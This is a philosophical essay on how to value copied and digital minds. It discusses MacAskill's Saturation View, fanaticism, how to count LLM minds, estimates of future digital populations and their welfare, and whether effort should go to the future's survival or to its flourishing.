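Copies can be hard to count, though. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise. Once insulation separates the halves, each could compute something different if its inputs changed, so there are two computers and two streams of experience. A machine with a spare for every part would not contain two people if the signals kept rejoining. If the insulation leaks at random, or if the components are unreliable, Bostrom thinks there could be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 0.85.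 A fractional pain would feel the same as a whole one, but there would be less of it, as there is when one person has a headache instead of two.

He adds that experience could fade in this way while surgeons replaced someone's neurons with electronics, with no change for the person to notice. This weakens Chalmers's argument that a fully electronic brain would be conscious.

### A billion Alices

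An experience could be real and still add less value than the one it repeats. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines a group of 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just enough time to scan them. We can either emulate one of them, Alice, N times or emulate N different people once each. The emulations would run on isolated computers without knowing about one another, and all the lives would be equally good. Copying Alice would probably be cheaper, because it takes only one scan.

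If the value of lives simply adds up, we should choose the cheaper option. Kent describes two ways to resist this. On "replication futility", running Alice's life again adds nothing, because the universe already contains it. On "replication inferiority", it adds something, but less than a new person would. He doesn't fully commit himself to either, but he can't escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be a less good thing to have created than a billion different people. He would be glad of an extra year as an emulation, but if someone also promised to repeat that same year exactly, his gratitude would be "at best muted". (Gustafsson and Kosonen, who argue that extra copies of you are good for you, ought to be more grateful.)

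Part of the intuition may be about fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice a billion lives and Bob none. Fairness would be a reason to divide the lives between them, but it doesn't show that a copy is worth less when there is nobody else to simulate.

Kent then supposes that a minor glitch gives one Alice a slightly different shade of color in part of her visual field for a moment. Such a small difference seems unlikely to turn a worthless copy into a valuable new life. Anyone who discounts exact copies should therefore also discount near-copies, and will need some measure of how different two lives are.

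He warns that such a measure could be dangerous, because people could use it to claim that the members of a group they disliked were all alike and so counted for less. He suggests treating any two humans now alive as infinitely far apart for practical purposes. But if the range of possible lives is limited in the right way, a large enough population must contain near-copies, and the populations longtermists hope for may be large enough.

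### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill asks readers to imagine a flash of creative insight far more wonderful than anything people have felt so far. In his example, another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so a civilization repeats that moment almost endlessly and nobody ever has the insight. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. He also compares lives with achievements and works of art. The thousandth expedition to reach the South Pole achieves less than the first, and replicas of Michelangelo's *David* add less and less value.

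In his replies, MacAskill relies mainly on choices within a single life. You could have an extremely long life full of different wonderful experiences, or you could repeat the best moment again and again. He thinks many people would choose the varied life even if they knew they would never get bored. Utilitarians don't regard the boundaries between people as morally fundamental, so he thinks they should want variety across lives too.

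Several critics suspect that boredom explains the intuition after all. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), Paolo Lammens argues that nobody can imagine an experience that never gets stale. If the welfare levels already include what people lose from a lack of variety, we count that loss twice when we also lower the world's value. A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses*, a copy of MacAskill's replies on another forum, says that if they had no memory of which experiences they had already had, they would choose the better experience even if it was a repeat.

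The case with forgetting seems more relevant to monocultures than the long life, because Alice's copies don't remember one another's lives. Many people who would hate to watch the same film forever would happily rewatch their favorite if they had forgotten it.

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill replies that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world and need not benefit anyone in it. He adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or wilderness apart from their effects on welfare. This is a good answer to people who already believe in such values, but it gives a strict welfarist no reason to accept them. Whenever total welfare rises in a fixed population, somebody is better off, even though nobody experiences the total.

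The Cosmos Institute agrees that a varied future is better but gives a different reason. People find out which lives are worth living by trying them and arguing about the results, as John Stuart Mill said of "experiments in living". If that is why variety matters, designers who filled a universe with different lives from a catalog would miss most of the benefit, because nobody would have discovered for themselves which lives were worth living.

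### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View provides the general form of what Kent asked for, a measure of distance and a rule for valuing near-copies. The theory can apply to whole lives, but MacAskill prefers to apply it to experiences. It works like this:

1. Each possible kind of experience is a type, and every type has a place in an imaginary landscape. Types differ in qualities such as joy, awe, complexity, and whether the experience is visual or auditory. How good the experience is doesn't form part of its type.
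2. The distance between two places represents how different the types are.
3. A good experience adds "intensity" to its own place and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. Beyond a certain distance it adds nothing.
4. A function φ converts the intensity at each place into "illumination". The function is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds no more illumination than the unit before, and eventually adds much less. Illumination can approach 1 but never exceed it.
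5. Bad experiences produce negative illumination in the same way. The value of the world is its positive illumination minus its negative illumination.

In symbols, the value of a world is:

∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

Here s is a place in the landscape, I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience there, and C(s) is the most value the place can hold. MacAskill assumes that C adds up to a finite amount over the whole landscape, so there is a limit to how good or bad any world can be.

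On MacAskill's theory, the value of a copy depends on how many already exist. He stresses that a second copy of a blissful life would be worth almost as much as the first. His theory therefore differs from a total view combined with Unification, on which an exact copy is worthless but changing the shade of a background object would restore almost all its value.

| View | What an exact copy adds | What a copy with one tiny difference adds |
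|---|---|---|
| Total view with Duplication | Full value | Full value |
| Total view with Unification | Nothing | Almost full value |
| Replication futility | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Saturation View | Almost full value at first, almost nothing later | The same |

For example, suppose that φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and that 10²⁰ copies of a life bring the intensity throughout its part of the landscape to 1. The next copy is then worth a quarter as much as the first, and after 10²¹ copies, the next is worth less than one percent as much. No number of copies can be worth more than 10²⁰ lives at full value, so a monoculture of Newberry's 10³⁰ lives would have less than one ten-billionth of the value it has on the total view.

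### A world with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a toy model that has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. Experiences in the center cell have welfare close to zero, between −0.01 and +0.01, and all others fall outside that range. An outer experience divides its intensity equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, which makes six cells for a type in the middle of a side and four for a type in a corner. A center experience affects only the center. The function is again φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

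In one example, a corner type has a total welfare of 8, the side type next to it has 6, and another corner type has −4. The first corner type adds 2 to each of four cells. The side type adds 1 to each of those four cells and two more. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, so the positive illumination is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The second corner type's suffering adds a negative intensity of 1 to four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2 and gives the world a value of 2.

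A single type can light at most six cells, so the value of a one-type world stays below 6. The eight outer types together light all nine cells, so the value of a varied world can approach 9. This table compares worlds with the same total welfare, either concentrated in one side type or divided equally among the eight outer types.

| Total welfare | Value with one type | Value with eight types |
|---|---|---|
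| 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 7.2 | 3.27 | 3.87 |
| 72 | 5.54 | 7.90 |
| 720 | 5.95 | 8.87 |

At a total of 0.72, variety hardly matters, and copying the best life would be the right choice if it produced even 10 percent more welfare. At the larger totals, a varied world with a welfare of 72 is better than a monoculture with 720. Giving up nine-tenths of all welfare for variety would then be justified under the theory, which could mean a large sacrifice for the people who live in such a world.

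MacAskill says a realistic landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each type of life lighting only a tiny area. A future of happy and very diverse people might therefore achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they were all broadly human. Lighting the rest would take alien and artificial forms of life. On this view, far fewer futures count as the best than they would for someone content with varied human happiness.

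A reader called Vitalik worried that the theory might favor inequality. If a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, it might favor using any extra resources to make one person a tycoon, because no tycoon exists yet. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the money makes the tycoon's life different in kind. Making one person happier than the others doesn't by itself add variety, and if variety stays the same, inequality never improves the world.

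### Is the escape from the Repugnant Conclusion built to order?

In the toy model, barely good experiences can add value only to the center cell, so a world with nothing else is always worth less than 1. A world with 10⁴⁹ experiences of each outer type, all at +10, is worth almost 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ barely good experiences makes it slightly better, but no number of them alone would be worth as much. The Mere Addition Paradox fails at the step where everyone moves to the same low level, because that move requires giving up the excellent types of experience, and therefore the variety.

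This depends on an assumption MacAskill calls "low-welfare confinement", which holds that barely good experiences, however numerous and varied, can't produce as much value as better ones can. The toy model sets this limit absurdly low, since a single experience at +1.2 in a side cell is worth exactly 1, more than any number of barely good experiences. A full version of the theory would avoid this by making illumination rise much more slowly.

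Lammens calls the assumption an "ad hoc mathematical patch". He sees no reason why barely good lives couldn't be more diverse than excellent ones. A commenter on MacAskill's replies suggests that the number of possible experiences might double with each added neuron. There could then easily be 10²⁰ barely good lives distinct enough to outweigh 10⁷ excellent ones.

MacAskill partly accepts the charge. He says we can treat the landscape as a way to organize our moral judgments, including the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. On this reading, the theory shows how someone can consistently reject the conclusion, but it gives no new reason to do so, because that judgment helped determine the landscape's shape.

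He also has an independent argument. A bicycle ride can be only just pleasant, but a creative insight or an experience of the sublime can't, and he knows of no large group of experiences that are always barely good. Kent suggested something similar in 2019, when he noted that lives barely worth living might all be alike in their drabness. (Kent also pointed out that discounting similar lives strengthens the case for feeding Nozick's utility monster, since the monster is unique and we are not.)

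This argument works best for experiences. "Rollercoaster" lives, whose great joys only just outweigh their miseries, could contain every type of joy. MacAskill's preferred version therefore implies that enough rollercoaster lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. He doesn't find this repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do. He could apply the theory to whole lives instead, but it would then favor helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, which he likes even less.

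### Tiny chances of vast value

The total view can favor a gamble on a larger population even when the gamble will almost certainly end in a bad or empty world. Suppose we could either guarantee a trillion people at +90 or take a one in 10²⁰ chance of 10³³ such people, with nobody existing if we lose. The gamble has ten times the expected value. Philosophers call this kind of preference fanaticism. For any excellent outcome and any probability, however small, a fanatical theory prefers that probability of some large enough prize to a guarantee of the excellent outcome. The total view does so even if losing means a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering.

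The Saturation View avoids this because value has a ceiling. If a guaranteed outcome has value V and the ceiling is M, a gamble between a prize and nothing can be better only if the chance of winning is greater than V/M. In the toy model, a world worth 4.5 is better than any such gamble with less than an even chance of winning.

A powerful argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Someone starts with a very good outcome and exchanges it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten times as much welfare. That looks like a good trade, so they make it again. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large, but the chance of winning it is only about 2 in 10²². Stopping at any particular trade seems arbitrary.

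The Saturation View gives a reason to stop making these trades. Suppose the toy world begins with a total welfare of 72, divided equally among the eight outer types. The first trade raises the value of the prize from 7.90 to 8.87, which is easily worth a 0.1 percent risk. The next two trades are also worth making, and they bring the value to about 8.999. The fourth trade isn't worth the risk, because ten times as much welfare would add only about a thousandth of a point.

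Diminishing returns alone would not stop a sufficiently vast prize from justifying any gamble. The logarithm of total welfare, for example, rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. MacAskill's reason for a ceiling is that the landscape is limited. That is a better reason than convenience, but someone who thinks the landscape is infinitely rich will ask why its total value should be finite.

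A ceiling on value also has a drawback. Once the world is close to the ceiling, any fixed benefit, however large, can fail to outweigh a slight harm to someone who is already badly off. MacAskill accepts this, but argues that large benefits can still outweigh such harms where little value has been realized so far.

### Do distant lives change the value of new ones?

A theory is separable if the people a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. Neither the average view nor the Saturation View is separable. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* discusses the usual "Egyptology" objection to such views, that we might need to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to create a new person.

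MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to give up separability, because whether a life is novel depends on what other lives there are. He thinks his theory departs from separability only mildly, since two populations affect each other's value only if they contain very similar lives. The ancient Egyptians, for example, would affect the value of creating new lives only if those lives were very much like theirs. If trillions of exact replicas of their society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

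Tobias Häberli doubts that this tameness helps much. On the Saturation View, an extremely deep, meaningful and happy life adds almost no value if enough similar people exist elsewhere, and we can't know whether distant aliens are that similar. MacAskill says such cases are unusual because they need enormous numbers of people. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion does too, so if it counts against the total view, such cases should count against the Saturation View.

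The problem is much worse if the universe is infinite. If it contains every type of experience infinitely many times, the landscape is already fully lit, and nothing we do can improve it. Bostrom also used the possibility of an infinite universe to argue against Unification. In his draft, MacAskill says one response is to accept that a fully lit world can't get better, but he prefers to measure the intensity of the light with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Adding a happy person would then make the world better by an infinitely small amount.

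Treating help in an infinite universe as an infinitely small improvement preserves the claim that helping someone is an improvement. But anyone unsure whether the universe is infinite would have to choose almost entirely as if it were finite, because even a tiny chance of an ordinary improvement outweighs an infinitely small one.

### When suffering stops counting

If misery saturates as happiness does, adding more of it eventually makes almost no difference. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against his theory. Häberli says that similar torture in the past doesn't make torture any less bad for the victim. A commenter on MacAskill's replies adds that factory farming might also count for less than many people think, since huge numbers of animals suffer in similar ways.

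Copied patients would be an even clearer case. Suppose a laboratory runs 10¹⁵ identical copies of one patient with a painful disease, and a trillion copies are enough to bring the negative intensity to 1. The table shows how much of the original badness remains as the laboratory cures more of them. It leaves out the happiness they would gain, which would also saturate.

| Patients still ill | Badness left on the total view | Badness left on the Saturation View |
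|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10¹³ | 1% | 91% |
| 10¹² | 0.1% | 50% |

Curing 500 trillion of the 10¹⁵ patients removes only a thousandth of the badness. If the patients instead had a thousand very different illnesses, with a trillion people suffering from each, their suffering would be about 500 times as bad. A laboratory that wanted this many patients would therefore do much less harm by making them all alike, even though just as many people would be in pain.

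The theory can rank a world where everybody has a life worse than nothing above an empty world. Suppose people in the toy world have varied joys but all suffer the same pain, and each has slightly more pain than joy. If their joys total 720 and their pain totals 800, the joys add 8.87 to the world's value and the pain subtracts only 5.96, for a total of about +2.9. This seems at least as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

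MacAskill replies that every theory with a limit on badness faces a similar problem once we are uncertain about the world. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering, and one option would add a barely good life if it is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is full. If the full universe contains enough suffering, a theory with a limit will rank this option above doing nothing. He also suggests setting the limit so high that additional suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, where our intuitions may be unreliable. That would help with ordinary cases, but digital minds could exist in such numbers.

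He considers letting suffering add up without limit while happiness still saturates. The patients would then count in full, but there would be a limit to how good the future could be and none to how bad. This would bring back fanaticism, since guaranteeing a billion galaxies of suffering could be better than near-certain utopia with a minute chance of something worse. If suffering instead saturates at a much higher limit than happiness does, some amount of varied suffering would be too bad for any happiness to outweigh, as on a lexical view.

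Some readers also doubted that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. A forum user called JKM would want less suffering, however similar or varied it was. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that variety makes torture worse, and he suggests that all bad experiences could belong to a single type. This would remove the incentive to make patients identical. But if the badness of suffering still had a limit, the pain of patients with completely different diseases would count toward the same limit, so additional suffering could come to matter little even when it was varied.

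A designer who accepted the Saturation View could still have other reasons to cure the patients. MacAskill offers the view as a ranking of outcomes and doesn't claim that people should always bring about the best one. If creators have duties to each person they create, copying a patient doesn't weaken her claim to a cure.

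## How should uncertain and unlike digital lives be weighted?

A designer has to know how many minds are running before deciding what a copy is worth. Emulations would be fairly easy to count, because each running copy of a brain would form its own memories from the moment it started. A thousand running copies would therefore ordinarily be a thousand people. Minds designed from scratch may be harder to separate into individuals. It is also hard to know whether they feel anything, or to compare their welfare with ours.

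### What counts as one mind?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, show the problem most clearly. Suppose a company runs one model on 10,000 servers, which are handling a million conversations. The model plays the company's usual assistant in every conversation, and in a tenth of them it also plays the same fictional detective. Each conversation has taken 500 steps of computation so far, one for every token (a word or piece of a word).

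| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| A character, across all its conversations | 2 |
| A server running the model | 10,000 |
| A conversation | 1,000,000 |
| A character within one conversation | 1,100,000 |
| A single step of computation | 500,000,000 |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the main candidates for where a chatbot's mind is located. Chalmers rejects the model because it is an abstract mathematical function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between conversations to fit one set of beliefs and desires. Servers are poor candidates too, since one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. That leaves the conversation, but a chatbot service may switch models partway through. Chalmers would still count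 one mind, because the second model continues where the first left off. Beckmann and Butlin think the case for counting two is stronger.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any mind lasts through a conversation. He argues that one step passes on too little to the next, since only the transcript and the unchanging model connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses its internal representations of earlier tokens. At token 101, the model Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 channels from the first hundred tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that little besides the transcript survives, but a system can pass along a lot of information without experiencing anything.

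Other writers prefer to count characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that we can often explain a conversation best by supposing that the character has a mind, although a user who types "You are a pirate" may get little more than pirate clichés. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that moral concern should be for the assistant character, not the underlying model.

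A hedonist who accepts the total view can avoid some of this dispute, because the pleasure in the million conversations adds up to the same total whether it belongs to one mind or to a million. On other views the count matters a great deal. Suppose the conversations contain 1,000 points of welfare. With a critical level of 10 points, one mind with all 1,000 adds 990 to the value of the world, but a million minds with a thousandth of a point each subtract almost ten million. Even on the total view, someone who picks the largest number in the table and assumes that each of those minds has as much welfare as a person will greatly overestimate total welfare.

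### How many might there be?

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts systems that look like minds and leaves open whether they feel anything. Shiller counts them by role, so a model that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. Adding up the likely uses gives a median estimate of about 5 million in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. For 2050, the mean is 12 billion and the high estimate is 91 billion.

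Shiller's second method starts from the world's supply of AI chips, which in a moderate scenario for 2050 can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second. If a thousandth of this goes to digital minds and each needs as much computing power as a human brain, which Shiller puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 32 million can run at once. If each needs only as much as a small language model, Llama-2 7B, processing 100 tokens a second, 23 billion can. The assumed computing power per mind alone changes the count about 700-fold. When the growth of computing power and the share for digital minds vary too, the estimates for 2050 range from about a thousand minds to more than 200 trillion.

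The 700-fold difference matters only if small minds have more welfare for their size than large ones. If welfare is proportional to computing power, 700 small minds have the same total welfare as one brain-sized mind, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the total.

Shiller also weights each kind of mind by its hours of activity and by a "mindedness" score. A system gets one to three points for each of five traits: stable goals, personality, the ability to act in an environment, learning and general intelligence. The score is the square of the total, divided by the highest possible square, 225. A virtual friend gets 14 points, for a score of 0.87. A "simulant", Shiller's term for a digital mind that lives its life in a simulated world for entertainment, art or research, gets the same score. But Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for only six hours a week and a simulant to run all the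 time, so one simulant has the weight of 28 virtual friends. Simulants are highly speculative, but they contribute a lot to the mean estimate because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of them.

Mindedness measures how closely a system resembles the beings we already care about, which may have little to do with how much it can enjoy or suffer. For example, a mind in constant pain but with little personality would score lower than a charming assistant that felt nothing.

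### Welfare ranges and experienced time

A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare a kind of being can have. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* compares 11 farmed species, including pigs, shrimp and silkworms, with humans by estimating how intense their pleasures and pains can be. The estimates assume hedonism. They also assume that a pleasure adds as much welfare as an equally intense pain takes away, which someone with a suffering-focused view might reject.

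This comparison is hard for shrimp and harder for digital minds. Animals have nervous systems and an evolutionary history in common with us, so similar behavior is some evidence of similar feelings. A language model learned to describe pain from human writing, so its descriptions would sound familiar whether or not it felt anything. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin suggest that some digital minds might have more intense feelings than any animal, and that others might be conscious but incapable of pleasure or pain. They know of few theories that explain what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant precisely enough to apply to a computer.

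A wide range of possible welfare doesn't make a life good. A mind that could be a hundred times happier or more miserable than any human would add nothing to total welfare if it felt neutral for its whole existence.

Speed also complicates the comparison. If a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as ours is in pain for an hour by the clock, it experiences about six weeks of pain. Shulman and Bostrom would count the six weeks. If only clock time mattered, slowing the computer down a thousandfold would make the same sequence of agonized thoughts a thousand times worse, even though the victim noticed no difference.

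Anyone who estimates the number of digital minds from computing power has to avoid counting speed twice, because faster minds need more hardware. Chips that could run 32 million brain-sized minds at human speed could run only 32,000 at a thousand times that speed.

### Multiplying the guesses

A common way to handle all this uncertainty is to multiply the best guesses together:

expected welfare = number of minds × probability of sentience × welfare relative to a human × subjective time

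Sentience here means the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Relative welfare is how good an hour of experience is for the digital mind, compared with a typical hour for a human, and is negative if the hour is bad. Subjective time is the number of hours a mind experiences each week, divided by the 112 hours a person spends awake.

This table works the formula for 2050 with two sets of inputs that a reasonable person could defend:

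| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Number of minds | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 9.13 × 10¹⁰ |
| Probability of sentience | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Relative welfare | 0.01 | 10 |
| Subjective time | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Equivalent number of humans | about 700 | about 340 billion |

The numbers of minds are Shiller's median and high estimates. The low probability is a conservative lower bound that the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have used for the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030. The high probability comes from Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that the chance of conscious digital minds within a decade might be at least 25 percent. (He put the chance that existing language models were conscious at 5 to 10 percent.) The low figure for subjective time is based on a virtual friend that is active six hours a week, and the high figure on a mind that is always active. The figures for relative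 welfare are guesses.

All the digital minds in the world matter about as much as the people of one village on the low inputs, and about forty times as much as everyone now alive on the high inputs. These results differ by a factor of 500 million. Even if everyone agreed about relative welfare, the results would still differ by a factor of 500,000. If the lives in the second column were bad instead of good, the total would be minus 340 billion.

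The formula also leaves out how the risk is distributed. If the minds all have the same basic design, probably either all of them can feel or none can. A 0.25 probability that all of them can feel gives the same expected total as certainty that a quarter of them can, but someone who dislikes gambling with the whole future will care about the difference.

### When the numbers swamp everything

The main objection to this method is that a large enough population can outweigh any degree of doubt. If Newberry's 10³⁰ digital lives had only a one in 10¹⁵ chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient lives would still be 10¹⁵, about a hundred thousand times the number of people alive. If the chance were ten billion times smaller, the expected number would be only 100,000. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between such tiny probabilities, yet the choice between them would determine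 whether digital minds matter more than everyone now alive or hardly at all.

The same thing happens without computers. About 10²¹ nematode worms are alive today. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and would have a thousandth of a human's welfare if it were, then in expectation the worms matter over a hundred times as much as humanity.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as 0.1 percent. A tiny difference in probability near the cutoff then matters enormously. With a 0.09 percent chance of sentience, the 10³⁰ lives would count for nothing, but with a 0.11 percent chance they would count as about 10²⁷ lives. Limiting how good the world can be, as the Saturation View does, avoids this jump but has that view's drawbacks.

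The objection is weaker against digital minds than against worms or other unlikely candidates for moral status, because few people who have studied the question think the chance that digital minds matter morally is tiny. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad estimates about a 70 percent chance that AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. He relies on several independent arguments, some of which don't require the systems to be conscious.

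But ordinary probabilities cause trouble too. On Newberry's method, the Sun can support about ten thousand times as many digital people as biological ones. If both kinds of life would be equally good, the formula favors digital people whenever the chance that they can feel is above one in ten thousand. Under the formula, a planner who was 99.9 percent sure that computers feel nothing should still fill the Solar System with digital people instead of biological ones, even though this would almost certainly produce no welfare at all. Few people with that much doubt would be willing to go ahead.

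### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. In the survey, a digital mind had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle, 50 percent that someone will create one by 2050, and 73 percent that someone ever will.

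Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long after its creation all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The medians include respondents who answered "never", but the means exclude them.

| Humans matched | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
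| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

Respondents who expected fast growth pointed out that software is easy to copy, and that enough computers to run huge numbers of digital minds would probably exist by the time anyone could create one. Others mentioned regulation, energy shortages and a lack of demand.

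The forecast for a trillion humans is the hardest to believe. One respondent calculated that a trillion minds would need 10²⁷ operations per second if each used as much computing power as a brain. That is thirty times the world's supply in Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050, and about a third of the supply in the most optimistic one. Minds as small as Llama-2 7B would need only 4 percent of the moderate supply, but each would need a human's capacity for welfare with less than a seven-hundredth of a brain's computing power. Few respondents expected super-beneficiaries to make up the difference. The median respondent thought minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity would account for only 7.5 percent of digital welfare after ten years.

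These forecasts concern how much welfare digital minds could have. Caviola and Saad asked separately how well their lives would go, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About a fifth of respondents expected digital welfare to be negative overall. Optimists thought that designers would make digital minds happy, or that happy ones would work and sell better. Pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and some thought that training, with its constant rewards and punishments, might be the worst part of their existence.

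A mean slightly above neutral gives little reassurance, because the scale doesn't measure how good or bad the respondents thought things would be. A small chance of terrible lives could outweigh a large chance of mildly pleasant ones. The sample also probably includes too many people who already thought digital minds were plausible or important, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Some respondents doubted that the questions made sense, because they weren't sure anyone can compare human and digital welfare or add it up across individuals.

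### A future without feeling

Suppose a civilization fills the galaxy with digital people who joke, fall in love and write poetry but feel nothing. A hedonist would put their total welfare at zero, as with Bostrom's unconscious workers, no matter how cheerful they seemed or how many there were. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents also doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience.

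The forum post *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* describes how the future could accidentally be filled with digital beings that feel nothing. Companies sell artificial friends that behave as if they were conscious. People grow attached to them, and experts disagree too much to correct any mistake. If conscious systems are harder to build, the companies have no reason to build them. Later, it becomes difficult to tell people that their digital friends and relatives feel nothing, especially when those friends and relatives deny it. The author thinks this outcome might be as bad as human extinction. Most people who give priority to preventing suffering would be less worried, because a galaxy without feeling would contain no suffering.

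A commenter on the post argues that the opposite mistake would be much worse. We might create digital minds that suffer on an astronomical scale and ignore them because they don't behave like humans or animals. The author replies that suffering is a specialized state that evolved to deal with our particular limitations, so engineers are unlikely to create it by accident. This makes such suffering seem less likely, but the argument isn't strong, because engineers also train artificial minds by rewarding success and penalizing failure, and nobody knows what else that process might reproduce. Mogensen and colleagues add that people may mistreat digital minds even after recognizing that they can suffer, as happened with factory farming.

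Precautions can be worthwhile even if sentience is unlikely. Suppose that protecting a trillion digital workers would reduce other people's total welfare by 10¹² points. If the workers can feel, each one's welfare would be +20 with protection and −20 without it, so protection would raise their total welfare by 4 × 10¹³ points. On the total view, protection is worthwhile if the chance that they can feel is above 2.5 percent.

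Under the formula, creating digital people is worthwhile even at similarly low odds that they can feel, but a cautious person can protect them without making the whole future depend on them. If they turn out to feel nothing, protecting them will have wasted some resources, while a civilization that replaced everyone with them will have lost everything. A civilization could guard against this by also keeping a large biological population. On Newberry's figures, giving up a tenth of the Solar System's digital minds would make room for about 10¹⁸ biological people per century.

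Mogensen and colleagues also suggest reducing the risk by not building doubtful cases. Designers could build only systems that have either all or none of the signs that, according to scientific theories of consciousness, a system might be conscious. This would help if one of the theories is roughly right, but not if Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive, because a computer could then have every other sign and still feel nothing.

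## Should effort go to the quality of the future or to its survival?

Nobody will create happy digital people if humanity dies out first. People who want the long-term future to go well therefore have to divide their effort between preventing such a catastrophe and improving the future if humanity survives. Longtermists have mostly worked on preventing catastrophes. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that improving the future deserves about as much priority, and perhaps more.

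### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill treats the value of the future as a product:

expected value = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

He uses "flourishing" to mean how valuable the future is if humanity survives, and measures it as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, roughly the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. In his sense, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct or if something happens this century that locks in a nearly worthless future, such as a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals.

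To illustrate, he supposes an 80 percent chance of survival and 10 percent flourishing, close to his own estimates. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Perfect flourishing would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

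The ratio depends heavily on the starting estimates. This table adds three pairs that Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers reasonable. The gains are in percentage points.

| Chance of surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
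| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

MacAskill (2025) says in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post introducing the series, that the argument doesn't work for people who think a catastrophe is very likely. One commenter, Seth Herd, replies that the people who have thought longest about controlling advanced AI put the risk far above 10 percent. But under the formula, the comparison reverses only for someone very pessimistic about survival. Raising flourishing to 100 percent adds more value than making survival certain whenever the chance of survival is higher than the current percentage for flourishing. With flourishing at 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of survival, it adds nine times as much.

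The ratio compares solving each problem completely, though, which nobody can do. Suppose a group could use its money to remove either a tenth of the risk of catastrophe or a thousandth of the shortfall in flourishing. Reducing the risk would add 0.2 points and improving flourishing only 0.072, so the group should work on survival even though flourishing is the bigger problem.

### What the illustration assumes

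The model gives extinction a value of zero and assumes that the future would be good on average. MacAskill says he concentrates on making good futures better, but doesn't deny that preventing astronomical suffering could be the top priority on some views. In draft work he estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. That is far less weight than suffering would need for a few terrible lives to outweigh a large flourishing civilization.

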